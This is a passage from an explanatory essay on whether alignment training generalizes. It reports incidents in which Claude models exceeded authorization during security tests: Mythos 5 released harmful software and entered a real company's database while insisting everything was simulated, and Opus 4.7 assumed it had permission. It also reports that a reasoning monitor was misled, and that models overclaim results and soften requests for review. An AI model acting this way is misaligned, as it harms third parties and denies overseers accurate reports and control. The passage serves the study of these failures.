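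For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model on texts about misaligned AIs and found that it behaved worse in similar settings, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, whether the documents described good or bad AIs made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues used different models, documents and training, any of which might explain why their improvements lasted.

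The evidence about known problems is more hopeful. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct ten alignment failures. The best method the agents found for reducing deception also worked in longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large, and it worked better than experienced researchers' ideas. But deception had already been identified as the problem, and developers might not know about all of a successor's faults before it took over.

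Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, gave a less optimistic summary in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, where one kind of training generalized and another didn't. Frequent failures to generalize are a serious problem for a developer who wants to give an AI moral values and then never intervene again.

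### The Claude models that entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had to find secret information in a fictional scenario. They were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

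In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 publicly released harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that everything around it was simulated.

Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value, and in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after investigating further. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. The researchers also reran the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might be doing real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether or not the world was real.

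Anthropic called this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also judged the behavior reckless, because the model kept pursuing its task when doing so could hurt people.

The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It later discovered its mistake and stopped at once, though in most reruns it continued.

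Anthropic found no sign that any of the models aimed to hurt people or hide what they had done, or that they had goals beyond the task. Mythos 5's behavior was closer to motivated reasoning, in which the pressure to finish a task leads to the conclusion that it is safe to go ahead. This is far from a goal of disempowering humanity, but a superintelligence that was indifferent to people could be very dangerous without being any more malicious.

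The incidents also show that knowing what is right may help little. A model that sincerely believed it must never harm real people could still harm them if it always found a reason to think they weren't real. Anthropic mentions that another model, Claude Fable 5, talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. So a morally aligned AI would need honest habits of thought as well as good values, especially if who got the Earth depended on its conclusions about which beings are conscious.

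These models did damage while pursuing a task set by humans, and nobody had given them goals of their own. An AI that was equally reckless about a goal it had invented would be no safer, and it would be harder to stop. People who favor self-directed AI could still fairly say that obedience was part of the problem here.

The incidents are more direct evidence about constraints. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released models have. Anthropic found that one set of these safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Another safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of simulations misled the monitor too. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

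Training seems to have been partly responsible, although Anthropic found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may get used to assuming it is in one. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on extra tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Staff found a version without those tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one, a decision it now considers a mistake. In a simulated copy of the situation, later models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

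The models were carrying out an attack because testers had asked them to, and Anthropic thinks they would be unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. But milder problems occur in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that convincingly claim to have achieved things they haven't, or that word their requests for review by other AIs in ways that discourage criticism. The post tentatively attributes the soft reviews to a general habit, learned in training, of playing down problems.

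### From current models to a successor

Some people who worry a great deal about future AI still think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what an average human would want. He thought it would be a close call but that he would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about later systems. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) likewise found that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. It was published before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins.

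A model that passes every test may still fail on rare occasions. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. An AI that ran the world might have millions of chances to do something irreversible, and a single failure might be disastrous. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real life, which Mythos 5's pre-release tests evidently did not.

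The least realistic part of testing a successor AI is that the AI can't succeed in going rogue. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that developers need to know how an AI behaves when it has a real opportunity to go rogue and succeed, but can't safely give it one. They have to train and test it in safe situations and hope that its good behavior extends to dangerous ones. That kind of generalization sometimes fails in the experiments described in this section.

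Researchers may also find it harder to learn why a stronger model did what it did. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. To understand the break-ins, investigators relied heavily on written reasoning, which still misled them at first. With less of it to read, they would have to depend more on examining a model's internal activity. For Mythos 5, that gave only weak evidence about whether the model believed what it was writing.
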